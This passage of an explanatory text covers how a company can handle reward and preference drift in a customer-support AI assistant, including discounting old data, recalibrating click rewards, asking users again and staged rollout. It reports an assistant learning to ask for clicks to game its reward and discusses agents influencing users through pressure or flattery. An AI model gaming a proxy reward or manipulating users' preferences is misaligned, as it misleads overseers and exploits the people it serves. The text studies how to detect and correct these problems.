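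The support company could run this test on its clicks. The redesign changed how often each kind of answer gets a click, so the test should detect the change, even though better answers still get more clicks and the best policy may be the same. But the test checks only the recorded reward, so it would miss the failed refunds unless the company used audited outcomes.

### Restarting or discounting

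A full restart discards all data from before the change. Discounting gives each piece of data a weight that shrinks with age. If the weight falls by 5% a day, the old data still have 60% of the total weight ten days after the redesign. The true click rate in billing chats has risen from 50% to 61.5%, but the discounted average is only 54.6%. With 5,000 billing chats a day, a restart would give a far better estimate.

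But the discounted average is more accurate than a restart for a topic with the same jump and only two chats a day. A restart leaves 20 chats, so the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The discounted average is 7 points too low, but it uses more data, so its total error is about 9 points. The company could restart the estimates for common topics and use discounted averages for rare ones.

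In simulations by Li and colleagues, training only on data since the last detected change did at least as well as discounting older data, and often better. Discounting was also sensitive to how fast the weights shrank, and it wasn't clear how to choose that rate in advance. Discounting does suit slow drift, because it doesn't require an alarm or a date for the change.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. In their version, NS-DPO, a pair collected at time t contributes

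−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

to the loss that training minimises. T is the present, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function. h measures how much more the new model favours the preferred response over the other one, compared with the original model. With γ at 0.95, a pair collected 20 steps before the newest counts 36% as much. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences by using answers to opinion questions from different groups of people, and by labelling responses with one reward model and then switching to another, either suddenly or gradually. They report that when preferences changed, NS-DPO clearly outperformed methods that ignored time, and that it matched DPO when preferences stayed the same. The experiments were designed so that the newest labels were correct. After the chat window redesign, NS-DPO would give more weight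 to the misleading clicks because they are recent.

Later work updates the scores as feedback arrives. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) infers satisfaction from a user's next message and trains a scorer on a random mix of old labelled examples and recent feedback. When Zhang changed the preferences every 500 steps, the scorer adapted. However, the scorer's labels come from a fixed model of how people express satisfaction, which was 70% to 76% accurate on five test sets. If users began to write "thanks" only to end a chat, the fixed model would misread them and the scorer would learn the mistake.

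### Recalibrating the signal

If the company has to keep the new chat window, it can correct the reward instead of discarding data. Let a be the click rate in unsolved chats and b the click rate in solved ones. With R equal to 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

(R − a) / (b − a)

This averages 1 for solved chats and 0 for unsolved ones, whatever a and b are. Before the redesign, a click counts as 1.125 and a missing click as −0.125; afterwards, they count as 2.18 and −2.18. The company can combine chats from both periods if it corrects each chat using the rates from that chat's period.

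The correction restores the incentive to solve problems but not the lost information. Rewards after the redesign are so noisy that the assistant needs about 12 times as many chats to learn as much. The company also has to estimate a and b from audits. After 200 random audits, the estimate of b − a has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, while the true value is 22.9 points. If some replies ask for a click and others don't, each kind needs its own rates, or the assistant can still get more reward by asking. Restoring the old window is simpler when possible.

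### Asking people again

When the target itself has changed, the company needs new information about what people want. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. The agent asks a question before acting if the notes don't make clear what to do, and updates the notes if the user corrects it afterwards.

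Liang and colleagues prove that using corrections after acting can limit an agent's errors when a user's preferences change. Suppose the preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, and the agent always believes it knows what to do. If it never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of errors can grow in proportion to T. If it updates its notes after the first error following each switch, the number of errors is at most proportional to K. For example, if a user switches from Coke to Sprite halfway through 1,000 requests, an agent that doesn't use corrections brings the wrong drink 500 times, while one that does brings it once.

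The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action and everything else that changed, but if the user has also changed their mind about breakfast, the agent will need another correction. Users also have to notice the error, and customers whose refunds silently fail don't notice. A missing click wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show the assistant what to do instead. The agent in the proof asks questions only when it is unsure, so the result doesn't rule out an agent that occasionally probes by asking whether an old preference still holds.

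In the experiments, language models played 40 users of a household and office robot and 20 online shoppers. Each agent learned the users' preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and gave it another test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
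|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the robot that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory because it relied on its outdated notes and stopped asking. The shopping agent that only asked questions, however, improved. Adding questions to corrections made no clear difference to the robot's performance after the change, as the 0.5-point gap was within the margin of error. The simulated users gave clear, honest corrections whenever the agent was wrong, which real customers often won't do.

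Not every user will write a correction. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) instead uses a simple rating to learn which aspects of a product each shopper wants in a summary of its reviews. It subtracts a baseline calculated from the shopper's past ratings, so a habitually generous rater doesn't skew what it learns. But like any relative score, the adjusted rating can hide a slow decline in quality.

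### Which changed preferences to follow

A request that contradicts an earlier one may reflect a considered change of mind, a passing mood or the agent's own influence. Liang and colleagues treat some moods as part of the context. In one of their examples, Kate usually wants Coke but asks for tea when she is sleepy, so the agent notes the exception and keeps the general rule. This works for drinks but doesn't settle what to do about Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. She wanted that instruction to apply precisely when she had a craving.

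One view is that an agent should follow what people want now. Son and colleagues give present preferences priority in training, and Liang and colleagues let a correction overwrite an old note. The argument for this is that people are entitled to change their minds, and a company has no obvious right to hold them to an old wish. But following present preferences rewards an agent for influencing people, as in Bob's case. Son and colleagues also point out that a model trained on today's preferences and then frozen will later serve users according to their old preferences.

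Giving priority to earlier preferences would mean following Alice's original instruction, at the risk of holding people to views they have abandoned for good reasons. A third position is to honour only the preference changes that would have happened without the agent, but this rules out helpful influence, such as Diana's exercise nudges, along with manipulation.

To check whether a changed request reflects a passing mood, the company can wait a few days, show the customer both requests and ask which one should stand. One reversal is weak evidence, since people in the ChatGPT study described earlier made a different choice in 32% of comparisons after only three days. Asking again doesn't rule out the agent's influence, because a customer it has persuaded may calmly endorse the new view and give reasons for it, as Bob would for his conspiracy theories.

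A randomised comparison can detect influence across a group. Suppose 60% of customers who use the current assistant want it to change delivery addresses itself, but only 40% of those who use the frozen version do. The current assistant probably caused the difference, but perhaps only by showing people what it can do. The company could describe the new ability to the frozen-version group and ask again. If their share rises to 60%, information explains the gap. If it stays at 40%, the company should look for pressure or flattery in the current assistant's replies before it rewrites the objective.

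How quickly an agent should act on a changed request also depends on the stakes. It can immediately switch from bringing Coke to bringing Sprite, because a mistake is minor and easy to reverse. A request to delete an account or remove a spending limit justifies a delay and a second confirmation, especially if the person set the limit to restrain themselves.

### Resuming in stages

After choosing a remedy, the company should first test it on saved logs, then let the assistant learn on 10% of chats, then on half, and finally on all of them. At each of these three live stages, it can repeat the check on 40 clicked chats, which takes two days at 20 audits a day. A fault as large as the redesign would pass one check 8% of the time, but it would pass all three only about once in 1,800 times if the checks are independent.

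The company should also reset the detector's CUSUM to zero. If the click now has a different normal error rate, the company should estimate that rate from audits made after the repair. Using the old rate would soon trigger another alarm, and including audits from the faulty period could make the detector too tolerant.

Six days of clean audits are good evidence that the company has repaired a window or a pipeline, but much weaker evidence that it has fixed a habit the assistant learned. The request for clicks took about 50 days to become common enough for a sensitive CUSUM to start rising, and if the reward still favours it, training may take just as long to bring it back. The company should therefore keep some customers on the frozen version for at least that long and count how often the old habit appears in the new assistant's replies.
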